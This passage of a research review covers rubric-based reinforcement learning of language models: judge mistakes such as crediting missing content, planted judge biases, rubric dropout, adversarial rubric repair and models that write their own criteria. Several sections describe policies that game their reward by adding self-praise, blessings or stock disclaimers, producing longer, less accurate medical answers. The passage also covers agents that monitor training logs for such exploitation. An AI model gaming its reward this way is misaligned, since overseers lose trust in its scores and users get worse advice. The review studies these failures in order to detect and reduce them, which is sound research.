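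GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have triggered the same mistakes more often instead of finding new ones. A developer could therefore test a judge for all three kinds of mistake before training.

Clearer instructions may not be enough. The grading prompt already told the judge to reject a response that missed any part of a criterion, except that a single example was enough for lists introduced by words such as "including". Under that exception, a response that mentions only poor feeding meets the criterion "names warning signs, including poor feeding and drowsiness", so a rubric writer who wants both signs has to state that both are required.

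### Credit for content that isn't there

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether a judge's verdict depends on the required content at all. They took 1,000 responses from training that had earned credit for a particular criterion, and GPT-5.5 edited each one in two ways. One edit deleted everything that met the criterion and kept the general remarks, and the other did the reverse.

| Judge | Still credited without the required content | Still credited without the general remarks |
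|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If the judge were accurate and the edits perfect, the middle column would be close to zero. For GPT-4o mini, deleting the required content removed only 11 percentage points more credit than deleting other content. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some responses, but that would explain these figures only if it happened most of the time.

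Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule differs by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines vary by region, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

One such error can change what the policy learns from the other responses to the same prompt. In the earlier GRPO example, response C said to take the baby to hospital and had an advantage of 0.14, while response D gave no useful advice and scored 4 out of 14. Suppose D also says "see a doctor if you are worried" and the judge counts this as advice to seek urgent care. D then scores 9 out of 14, the same as C, which raises the group's mean from 0.607 to 0.696 and lowers C's advantage to −0.29. Training now makes the hospital advice less likely, although the judge scored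 C correctly.

In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives three scores on each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The credit for the criterion is the lowest of the three. A small separate model also tries to answer factual questions from the response alone, and the policy gets a higher reward when that model succeeds. The method also revises the criteria and weights between training stages.

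With this method, Qwen3-4B scored 13.0% for accuracy on HealthBench Hard, compared with 10.6% for ordinary GRPO. But removing the evidence checks lowered the score by only 1.2 points, while freezing the criteria and weights lowered it by 3.2. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, scored 13.3% without any of these changes. The deletion test is therefore stronger evidence that the problem exists than these scores are that the method fixes it.

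### Biases planted on purpose

A judge usually has several biases at once, and nobody knows exactly what they are. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known ones instead. Their environment, CHERRL, uses this reward:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × *b*

A second judge sets *b* to 1 if the response contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The feature could be certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the response itself or a layout. The researchers record the ordinary score separately, so they can see when the policy starts to earn reward mainly from the bonus.

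They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, planting one bias at a time, and the policy exploited it in six of the eight settings. The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. The ratio is the odds that a good response has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
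|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Health questions | Layout | Not given | Not seen |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Following instructions | Layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
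| Following instructions | Blessings | Not given | Not seen |

Within each task, exploitation began earlier when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that if good responses often contain a feature, training reinforces the feature along with the responses. This fits GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage. But there were only six runs, and some features may be easier for the model to come across by chance.

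Once exploitation began, it spread quickly for every feature except layout. When the researchers directly asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A policy can exploit a judge's bias only as fast as it can learn to produce the favoured feature.

Training with the self-praise bonus did the most damage, lowering the HealthBench score from 42.8% to 36.1%. Training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4%.

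Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs. It sees the prompts, rubrics, responses and total reward, but not the planted bonus. The best version's estimates of when exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that looked at each step in isolation missed three of the six cases, probably because a blessing or a boast looks harmless until it appears in many responses. The test was easier than real training in one respect, because each run had a single, large bonus for a clearly defined feature. Smaller, overlapping biases would be harder to spot.

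### Stopping in time

A developer who knows when a policy has started to get worse can stop training and keep an earlier version. The training reward doesn't show the decline, and checking every version with three strong judges is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal, which they call the self-internalization gap, in the policy's own probabilities.

At each check, the policy writes ten responses to a prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how likely the same policy would be to write those responses without seeing the rubric:

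gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the two averages are −1.1 and −0.8, the gap is −0.3. Each token is on average about 26% less likely without the rubric, since *e*^−0.3 is 0.74. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same text without the rubric as it would with it.

With GPT-4o mini as judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, although the training reward kept rising. In every run, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, and the two correlated at 0.91 or higher within each run. Computing the gap requires only extra responses from the policy, not a judge.

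In the same check, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical prompts when it could see the rubric. Without the rubric, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini never scored above 0.38. Training was therefore limited less by a lack of medical knowledge than by the model's failure to infer the rubric's criteria.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to slow the decline. At each training step, their method drops a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. A shortcut that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing whenever the method drops that criterion.

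Suppose two responses each lead the rest of their group by four points, one on a single four-point criterion and the other on four one-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average two points. But the first is always four or zero, while the second is between one and three about 88% of the time. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from responses that are better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

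They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, grade responses to prompts from other datasets. The table shows results for the eight-billion-parameter model. Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600, and false credit is the share of criteria that GPT-4o mini accepted and Claude rejected over those steps.

| Subject and measure | No dropout | 50% dropout |
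|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best score | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Medicine, late score | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine, false credit | 40.4% | 37.2% |
| Science, best score | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Science, late score | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Science, false credit | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Stopping the runs without dropout at their peaks would have given scores about one point higher in medicine and ten points higher in science than continuing with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

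The smaller gains may be noise. Yang and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter model in medicine twice with 50% dropout, and it scored 26.2% and 23.1% late in training. Without dropout it scored 23.2%, so only the first run showed a gain. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be noise, but it comes from single runs.

Dropping too many criteria leaves a rubric that misses important qualities, and with 60% dropout the medical score was slightly lower than with no dropout. Dropout is also less likely to remove a requirement that several criteria repeat. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes the requirement half the time, and this raised the largest model's scores by 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

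Yang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method of Tyagi and colleagues, which gives more weight to criteria on which the current responses differ. The late medical score was 27.0%, lower than with no change to the rubric. The simplified version left out some of the original's smoothing and balancing, but the result is still a reason for caution, since the criteria on which responses differ may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

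### An accurate judge with an incomplete rubric

A better judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the original model's medical answers with those of a policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The same panel made both comparisons, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

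The panel also marked several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the original model's. When judging without a rubric, the judge had to give a mark for conciseness and place a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. This put long answers at a disadvantage, so different instructions might have produced a smaller majority for the original model. But the trained policy's answers also had more factual errors, which matter whatever length a reader prefers.

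Neither of the earlier warning signs revealed this problem. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 31.6%, and its self-internalization gap kept closing until the end, but both measure how well answers satisfy a rubric. On HealthBench's own questions, judges without a rubric preferred the original model in 57% of the cases where judging with a rubric and judging without one each had a clear winner.

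Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training rubrics. About 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs much more easily than all the ways an answer can mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, had the largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

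When answers to a prompt met more of the inclusion criteria, they tended to be longer and to contain more incorrect claims. The proportion of claims that were incorrect hardly changed, so these answers seem to contain more errors because they make more claims, not because the claims are less careful. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training a policy on rubrics with more penalties. They suggest doing that, or updating the criteria during training. Rubric quality may also matter, since Mehta and colleagues saw no systematic decline when they trained on experts' rubrics.

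### Criteria that count only together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers another explanation for the same reversal. When a reward adds up points, a policy can make up for missing the most important advice by meeting several easier criteria. The paper's proposed remedy, protocol-level rubrics, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its points only if the response meets every criterion in it. A language model does the sorting once, before training. It also writes a failure clause for each group, which names a mistake that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care.

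In the fever example, adding up points left responses C and E tied at 9, although E never mentions a hospital. Suppose the criteria were grouped, with the hospital advice and avoiding aspirin in one group (9 points) and the threshold and the warning signs in another (5 points). C meets only the first group's criteria and still earns 9 points. E meets every criterion except the hospital advice, so it loses the first group's 9 points and earns only 5.

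The scores depend heavily on how the language model groups the advice. If it groups the hospital advice with the threshold, and the warning signs with avoiding aspirin, C earns nothing and E earns 6. The model therefore has to identify which pieces of advice belong together.

The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases to see which changes each reward would encourage. The figures are changes in the reward, in points out of 100.

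| Edit | Criteria added up | Protocol-level rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the rewards by about one point. When the reward was the sum of the criteria scores, deleting the key advice lowered it by no more than a change of wording could, while mentioning an extra item raised it by seven points. A developer can run this test before spending anything on training.

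The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B three times with each reward. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, and appropriateness is the score on its consensus criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
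| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

On one prompt, "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on added-up criteria replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. The policy trained with protocol-level rubrics wrote 5,300 characters and met both. Length alone doesn't explain the low scores, though, since a tighter length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness.

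Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the appropriateness that training had removed. Because the wording stayed the same, this is better evidence about the cause than a correlation. Most of the loss remains unexplained, so the shortage of penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may also contribute.

A single overall mark, given with the whole rubric in view, did as well as the protocol-level rubric. This implicit aggregation worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, and it needs no new groups or clauses. A developer could reasonably try it first, but would lose the separate verdicts. Grouping also depends on a judge that enforces every part of a requirement, and the most common mistake in the exploitation study was giving credit when only part of a requirement was met.

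Even the best of these policies scored much lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. When judging medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the protocol-level policy's in 67% of the pairs it could decide, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%. It is therefore unclear whether this training improved the answers overall. Training on added-up criteria lowered appropriateness most in medicine, by 28.9 points, compared with 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 points in writing.

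### Attacking a rubric before training

Sadler's test for a list of criteria was that nobody should be able to find a poor work that is strong on all of them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this part of the test. Their method, RubricArmor, searches for such responses and repairs the rubric before any training begins:

1. A language model writes a response that should meet every criterion but contains a serious fault.
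2. The usual judge checks that the response gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The method accepts the revision if the faulty response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The cycle runs up to seven times and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. For the fever rubric, the attacking model might write an answer that meets all four criteria but also recommends an ice bath. The repaired rubric would penalise either ice baths or any dangerous way of cooling a baby. The broader criterion would cover more faults but be easier for the judge to misapply.

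Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which the better response was known. Average accuracy in identifying the better response was 70.1% with rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote directly from the prompts and 77.1% with the repaired rubrics. The method from *Chasing the Tail*, which refines rubrics by comparing strong responses, reached 74.0%. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, with the average number of criteria on one benchmark rising from 4.4 to 4.7.

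The attack needed both a written response and a deliberate fault. Accuracy was 71.7% when the model described possible faults without writing a response, and 72.8% when it wrote responses that met the rubric but had no deliberate fault. A concrete bad answer gives the other models something to check, whereas a list of imagined faults can lead to criteria that penalise good answers.

The researchers also trained three small models on rubrics from RubricArmor and several other methods. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the *Chasing the Tail* method. The gain was smaller for the stronger Qwen3-4B, from 40.0% to 42.4%, and rubrics written directly from the prompts gave 41.7%.

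The policies trained on repaired rubrics did best on every measure that corrected for length or style, so longer answers probably don't explain the gains. This is only indirect evidence that these policies exploited the reward less. A direct test would track the exploitation rate during training. The attacks find faults in the rubric but not mistakes by the training judge, which could still give a policy credit for advice it never gave.

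## Models that write and revise their own criteria

In most of the methods described so far, the rubric comes from a person or from a model that is not in training. Some developers now have the model being trained write its own rubric, which costs less than asking experts or a stronger model and lets the criteria change as the model does. But a model that sets its own standard may choose one it already meets. The designs below differ most in how they decide whether a new criterion is good. Some rely on an outside anchor, meaning something the model can't influence, such as a known answer or a physician's rubric.

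### Kimi K2: people write the criteria, the model judges

In July 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model that ranks its own responses using criteria supplied by people. *Kimi K2* (2025) calls the method a self-critique rubric reward. When a prompt has no checkable answer, K2 writes several responses, compares them in pairs and ranks them. Core criteria cover general qualities such as clarity and relevance. A second group forbids known tricks for scoring well, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the response is good. Annotators wrote a third group for particular kinds of request. Some criteria are mandatory, and K2 sets the weight of each of the others in a given comparison.

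Moonshot first trained K2 to judge responses using a mixture of public and in-house preference data, according to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025). During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge on K2's latest responses to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Because the right verdict on these responses is known, the judge can learn from its mistakes, and Moonshot expected it to get better at judging essays and advice too. This is plausible, but learning to spot a wrong proof may not help a judge recognize a dull story. Moonshot did not publish a comparison with a judge that lacked these updates, so their effect is unknown.

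### RLCER: criteria that go with correct answers

The designs of 2026 have the model write the criteria as well. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, use known answers to decide which criteria to keep. Their method, RLCER, trains a model on mathematics questions. An ordinary verifiable reward treats all correct solutions alike, whether the reasoning was sound or lucky, and RLCER adds a reward for the reasoning:

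1. The policy makes eight attempts at a question.
2. The same model, with different instructions, reads each attempt and writes criteria for good reasoning, worth between −5 and +5 points each.
3. A separate judge, which stays fixed, decides which attempts meet each criterion.
4. The method keeps a criterion only if meeting it correlates with reaching the correct answer, with a correlation above 0.2 across the eight attempts.
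5. The policy earns +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus up to 1 point for meeting the surviving criteria. As the rubric writer, the model earns more when a larger share of its criteria survive.

A correct answer with the worst reasoning therefore gets a higher reward (1) than a wrong answer with perfect reasoning (0), so the model can't gain by satisfying its own rubric at the expense of the answer.

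The filter is noisy, though. Suppose four of the eight attempts are correct, and four attempts happen to meet an irrelevant criterion. The criterion passes if at least three of the four attempts that meet it are correct, which happens by chance in 17 of 70 possible arrangements, or about 24% of the time. Irrelevant criteria will often pass on a single question, but they have no consistent effect over thousands of questions. If all eight attempts are correct, or all are wrong, no correlation exists and no criterion passes.

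In one question, the model had to count the years between 2013 and 10000 whose four digits are consecutive numbers in any order, as in 2013. The correct answer is 149, but the model listed many of the years by hand and answered 131. The rubric it then wrote deducts two points for listing cases by hand instead of using a permutation formula, and awards three points for ruling out in advance the sets of digits that need no further checking. These criteria describe a method without revealing the answer.

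RLCER raised the average score on seven tests by 1.3 points for an eight-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points for a four-billion-parameter one, compared with training on correct answers alone. The gains are small, and each model did worse on one test, but the models trained only on mathematics and the tests also covered science and engineering.

Sheng and colleagues also removed the reward for correct answers, leaving only the reward for reasoning. The policy still improved, while a policy given random rewards did not. They conclude that the criteria provide a useful signal without outcome rewards. But the filter in step 4 still used the correct answers to choose the criteria, so the experiment reduced the method's dependence on known answers without eliminating it. This dependence limits the method's use, because tasks with known answers have the least need for rubrics.

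### EvoLM: later responses count as better

EvoLM, which also has one model write both the rubrics and the responses while a small judge stays fixed, does without known answers. Li and colleagues treat a rubric as a hidden explanation of why one response is better than another. In theory, a good rubric makes the preference likely under the Bradley–Terry formula, with the judge's scores as the strengths. In practice, the rubric writer's reward is simpler. If the judge gives the preferred response a score of *J*₊ and the other *J*₋, the rubric earns

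0.7 × (*J*₊ − *J*₋) + 0.3 if the rubric is in the required format

If the judge scores the two responses 0.8 and 0.5, a correctly formatted rubric receives a reward of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51. The model trains for 50 steps as a policy and 50 as a rubric writer, then repeats the cycle.

EvoLM builds the pairs from the model's own responses. One method treats later responses as better than earlier ones. In another, the model guesses which question a response was answering and then answers the guessed question. The original response counts as better because the new one may have drifted off the subject. In a third, the model answers once with a rubric in view and once without, and the answer written with the rubric counts as better. All three methods assume which response is better, and EvoLM has no outside standard to check those assumptions against.

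Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with Qwen3-1.7B as the judge, and tested it on 12 benchmarks.

| Source of the training reward | Average of 12 tests | Two coding tests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 59.7% | 57.1% | 28.3% |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 61.9% | 45.5% |
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 67.5% | 66.1% | 45.9% |
| Rubric writer trained first, then fixed | 68.3% | 74.0% | 35.1% |
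| EvoLM | 69.3% | 77.4% | 42.2% |

EvoLM has the highest average. The fairest comparison is with the untrained Qwen3-8B, because it shows what training the rubric writer adds. EvoLM scored 1.8 points higher on average, but the whole gain came from the two coding tests, and it did very slightly worse over the other ten. It also did worse on AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended answers, which are the main reason for using rubrics.

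The researchers tested whether it mattered how the pairs were built by training versions with each method alone and with all three together. Policy averages ranged from 67.8% with all three methods to 69.3% with only the later-is-better rule, so the choice seems to matter little. But every version assumed something about which response was better, and none used randomly ordered pairs or pairs labelled by people. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much harm a wrong assumption would do, or how much an outside source of judgments would help.

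EvoLM also compares its rubrics with those of experts. For questions from HealthBench and ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, GPT-4.1 used the experts' rubrics to decide which of two responses was better. With EvoLM's rubrics, the small judge agreed with 58.4% of these decisions on HealthBench, compared with 53.0% for rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B and 52.5% for GPT-4.1's. On ResearchQA, the corresponding figures were 59.3%, 57.2% and 51.0%. Training brought the criteria closer to the experts' without any expert taking part, but the judge still disagreed with the experts' rubrics on about four pairs in ten on both benchmarks.

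### EvoRubrics: a tie to physicians' rubrics

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, tie the model's criteria to prepared rubrics and then test what happens without the tie. They used HealthBench, with 4,000 conversations for training and 1,000 hard ones for testing. The policy and rubric writer are two sets of small adjustments to the same underlying model. At each step, the policy writes four answers and the rubric writer four rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the four rubrics. A rubric's reward has four equal parts:

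- **Separation:** how widely its scores vary between answers, measured by standard deviation.
- **Variety:** how much its criteria differ from one another in meaning.
- **Alignment:** how closely it resembles the physicians' rubric, according to the judge.
- **Usefulness for revision:** how much the answers improve, by the physicians' rubric, when the policy revises them with the new rubric in view.

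The variant without a tie drops alignment and measures revision with the new rubric instead of the physicians', so a rubric gets a higher reward if the policy can easily improve its own score on it. A criterion that requires a disclaimer would do well by this measure, because the policy can add one to any answer.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The two medical columns show the average share of available points the model earned. The MT-Bench column shows a score out of ten for the first answer in a conversation, and the FollowBench column shows the share of requests for which the model met every constraint.

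| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 56.0% | 7.82 | 47.8% |
| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.04 | 32.5% |
| EvoRubrics, tied to physicians' rubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.74 | 53.9% |
| EvoRubrics, no tie | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.55 | 34.5% |

Without the anchor, the policy kept about four-fifths of the gain on HealthBench but did worse than the untrained model on the other three tests. One of those three was also medical, so concentrating training on one subject doesn't fully explain the drop. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that an anchor matters.

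This is only one experiment on one small model, and it changes two parts of the reward at once. The policy trained on fixed physicians' rubrics also scored below the untrained model on the same three tests, so using physicians' rubrics does not guarantee that skills carry over. The tied version seems to have benefited from combining the physicians' standard with changing criteria.

Ding and colleagues call the variant without a tie "fully self-supervised", which overstates its independence. Its reward no longer uses the physicians' rubrics, but its instructions still contain much of what people decided about medical rubrics, since they list HealthBench's five categories of criteria and include ten sample criteria. Both versions also depend on an outside judge, and training begins by fine-tuning the model on answers from DeepSeek-R1.

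Some of the rubric writer's criteria were plainly wrong. For a question about urgent signs of severe throat swelling, one rubric deducts six points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care and seven for listing specific signs such as stridor, a harsh noise when breathing. Both criteria appear to have been meant to add points. Standard deviation can't detect such an error, because a criterion that subtracts six points for good advice can spread the scores as widely as one that adds six. The alignment and revision scores could penalise it, but they assess the rubric as a whole, and one bad criterion among eleven may make little difference.

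### RACE: new rubrics learn from old ones

In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identify a weakness in EvoLM's fixed schedule. When they trained a model using EvoLM's method, all eight responses to a prompt received the same score in 32% of cases at step 200 and 44% at step 1,000, and these cases gave GRPO no training signal.

When a group of responses has tied or nearly tied scores, the RACE method checks whether the cause is the responses or the rubric. If the responses are nearly identical in wording and meaning, better criteria would not help, so the method leaves that group out of training. If the responses differ, it attributes the tie or near-tie to the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for later use. Once enough groups have uniformly high scores, training switches from the policy to the rubric writer, and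 it switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

The rubric writer learns by producing new rubrics for the stored pairs. Its reward is

(new score of the first response − new score of the second) / old difference in score

limited to the range from −1 to 1, where the first response is the one the old rubric scored higher. A very small old difference counts as 0.05, so that the division remains stable.

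Suppose the old rubric gave two answers 0.85 and 0.75. A new rubric that gives them 0.9 and 0.5 earns the maximum reward, because the difference has grown from 0.1 to 0.4. One that gives them 0.5 and 0.9 earns −1, even if the second answer is actually better. RACE selects these pairs because the old rubric scored the two answers almost equally, but the old rubric's ranking is least reliable when the scores are that close. About 5% of the stored pairs had almost no difference in score, and when the scores are exactly equal, a fixed rule picks the order.

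RACE therefore has no external check on its criteria. The judge, again Qwen3-1.7B, stays fixed, but it assesses only how well a response meets the criteria it is given. Even so, the policy averaged 73.0% on eight tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM, 71.0% with rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 70.1% with rubrics from the untrained model. The RACE results cover three training runs. The others come from earlier reports, so a two-point difference is less certain than it would be in a direct comparison.

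The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time. Letting the policy learn from every group lowered the average to 70.8%, a fixed schedule to 71.3%, and fixed thresholds to 72.1%. These experiments test when to update the policy and the rubric writer, but not whether the old rubric put the pairs in the right order, which people or a stronger model could check by relabeling them.

### What evolved criteria look like

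For one problem, Chen, Jiang and colleagues show the criteria that RACE wrote at three points in training. The problem is to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The answer is 144, the area of a square with sides of 12.

| Step 50 | Step 350 | Step 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct value, 144 | Sets up equations for perimeter and area | Sets up perimeter and area |
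| Derives the perimeter relation | Substitutes *y* = 24 − *x* to get *A* = 24*x* − *x*² | Maximises the area |
| Uses an appropriate method of maximising | Identifies a valid argument for the maximum | Justifies that the best shape is a square |
| Explains why the best shape is a square | Gives 144 with a justification | Gives 144 square units |
| Is clear and flows logically | | Progresses clearly from set-up to solution |

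The criteria at step 350 are the most specific and probably the easiest for a small judge to check, but they are also the most likely to be unfair. A student could prove the answer in one line without the substitution, because two numbers that add up to 24 can't have a product greater than 12². That proof would fail the second criterion. By step 700, the substitution is gone and the rubric looks much like the one at step 50. All three versions include the answer, so the model had to solve the problem before it could write the rubric.

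Over 100 prompts, the share of criteria that were only short labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9% between steps 50 and 700, while the share containing a specific expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. The researchers warn that these statistics describe the form and wording of rubrics, not how well they separate good responses from bad ones. Their more direct measurements support the warning. The share of groups in which every response got the same score hardly changed, from 24.2% to 22.4%, and the average spread of scores within a group shrank from 0.073 to 0.064. In nearly all the tied groups, every response scored at least 0.8. The criteria became more specific, but the policy improved too, and the new rubrics only kept up with it.

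EvoLM's rubrics changed in a similar way. In one mathematics rubric, a single criterion containing the expected answer ended up with 80% of the weight. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a weak judge can match an answer more reliably than it can follow a proof. But this works only if the expected answer is correct. When the same model writes the rubric and the solution, it may make the same mistake in both, and the judge will give a wrong answer a high score.

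### SkillCoach: evolved rubrics against human references

Another way to test whether revision helps is to compare the rubrics before and after with what people would have wanted. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that use "skills", which are written procedures for particular kinds of work, sometimes with scripts attached. A company's library may contain several similar skills, and an agent can pick the wrong one, skip a step and still get an acceptable result by chance. SkillCoach's rubrics therefore assess whether the agent chose the right skills, followed them, combined them in the right order and checked its work. A separate test is used to determine whether the task succeeded.

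SkillCoach revises each rubric instead of training a rubric writer. A model writes the first version from the task, the skills and some sample runs. Agents then attempt the task, a judge scores them, and another model proposes a small change to the rubric, such as requiring evidence that a script actually ran. The method accepts the change only if it improves several quality measures on runs the proposing model hasn't seen. A change can't delete an essential step or let an agent pass after choosing the wrong skill.

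Human annotators took 50 cases from 10 kinds of task held out from training and listed the right skills, the essential steps, their order and the final checks for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the rubrics with these lists.

| Measure | First version | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Essential points that the rubric can assess | 71.6% | 83.7% |
| Usability for a judge, out of 100 | 81.5 | 94.3 |
| Requirements with no basis in the task | 2.0% | 0.0% |
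| Agreement with the reference on which runs to accept | 82.0% | 96.0% |

Revision made the rubrics more complete without adding invented requirements, which often make longer rubrics worse. The last row corresponds to about 48 correct cases instead of 41. Zhu and colleagues note that this was not a new human annotation study. People wrote the references, but a model judged how well each rubric matched them, and nobody checked a sample of those judgments by hand.

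The researchers also used the rubrics to select examples for training. Qwen3.5-9B completed 14% of tasks before training, 18% after training on all successful runs, 28% after training on runs selected with the first rubrics, and 32% with the revised ones. For Qwen3.5-4B, the figures were 8%, 6%, 16% and 24%. For the larger model, selecting runs with the first rubrics added ten points over using all successful runs, while revising the rubrics added only four more, or two tasks if the test used the same 50 cases.

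SkillCoach's results provide little evidence about models that set their own standards, because its anchors are unusually strong. People had already written the correct procedures, and the rubric only had to describe how to follow them.

### The circularity objection

A model that writes its own criteria may come to reward what it already does well. Its reward then rises, but nothing in the training loop shows that anyone else would judge its outputs to be better. Shan and Shao list feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the evaluator as risks of updating a policy and its rubrics together. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify biases that the policy and rubric writer share.

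For RLCER, Sheng and colleagues needed sample rubrics to teach their model the format, so they asked a stronger model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, to write them from a question and a response. It produced only criteria that described what was already in the response. They had to instruct it to write rubrics on which the response would score below the midpoint, which forced it to look for weaknesses. If a capable model treats an answer it didn't write as the standard, a model judging its own answers could easily do the same.

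The objection covers two different failures. The criteria may be too easy, or they may be wrong.

These designs deal fairly well with easy criteria. EvoLM and RACE give the rubric writer no reward for a saturated criterion, and RLCER discards such criteria. Sheng and colleagues also trained a version that rewarded the rubric writer only for using the right format. Its criteria became easier for the policy to satisfy, and their correlation with correct answers stayed flat. With the full reward, which also favoured useful criteria, the criteria became harder to satisfy and the correlation rose.

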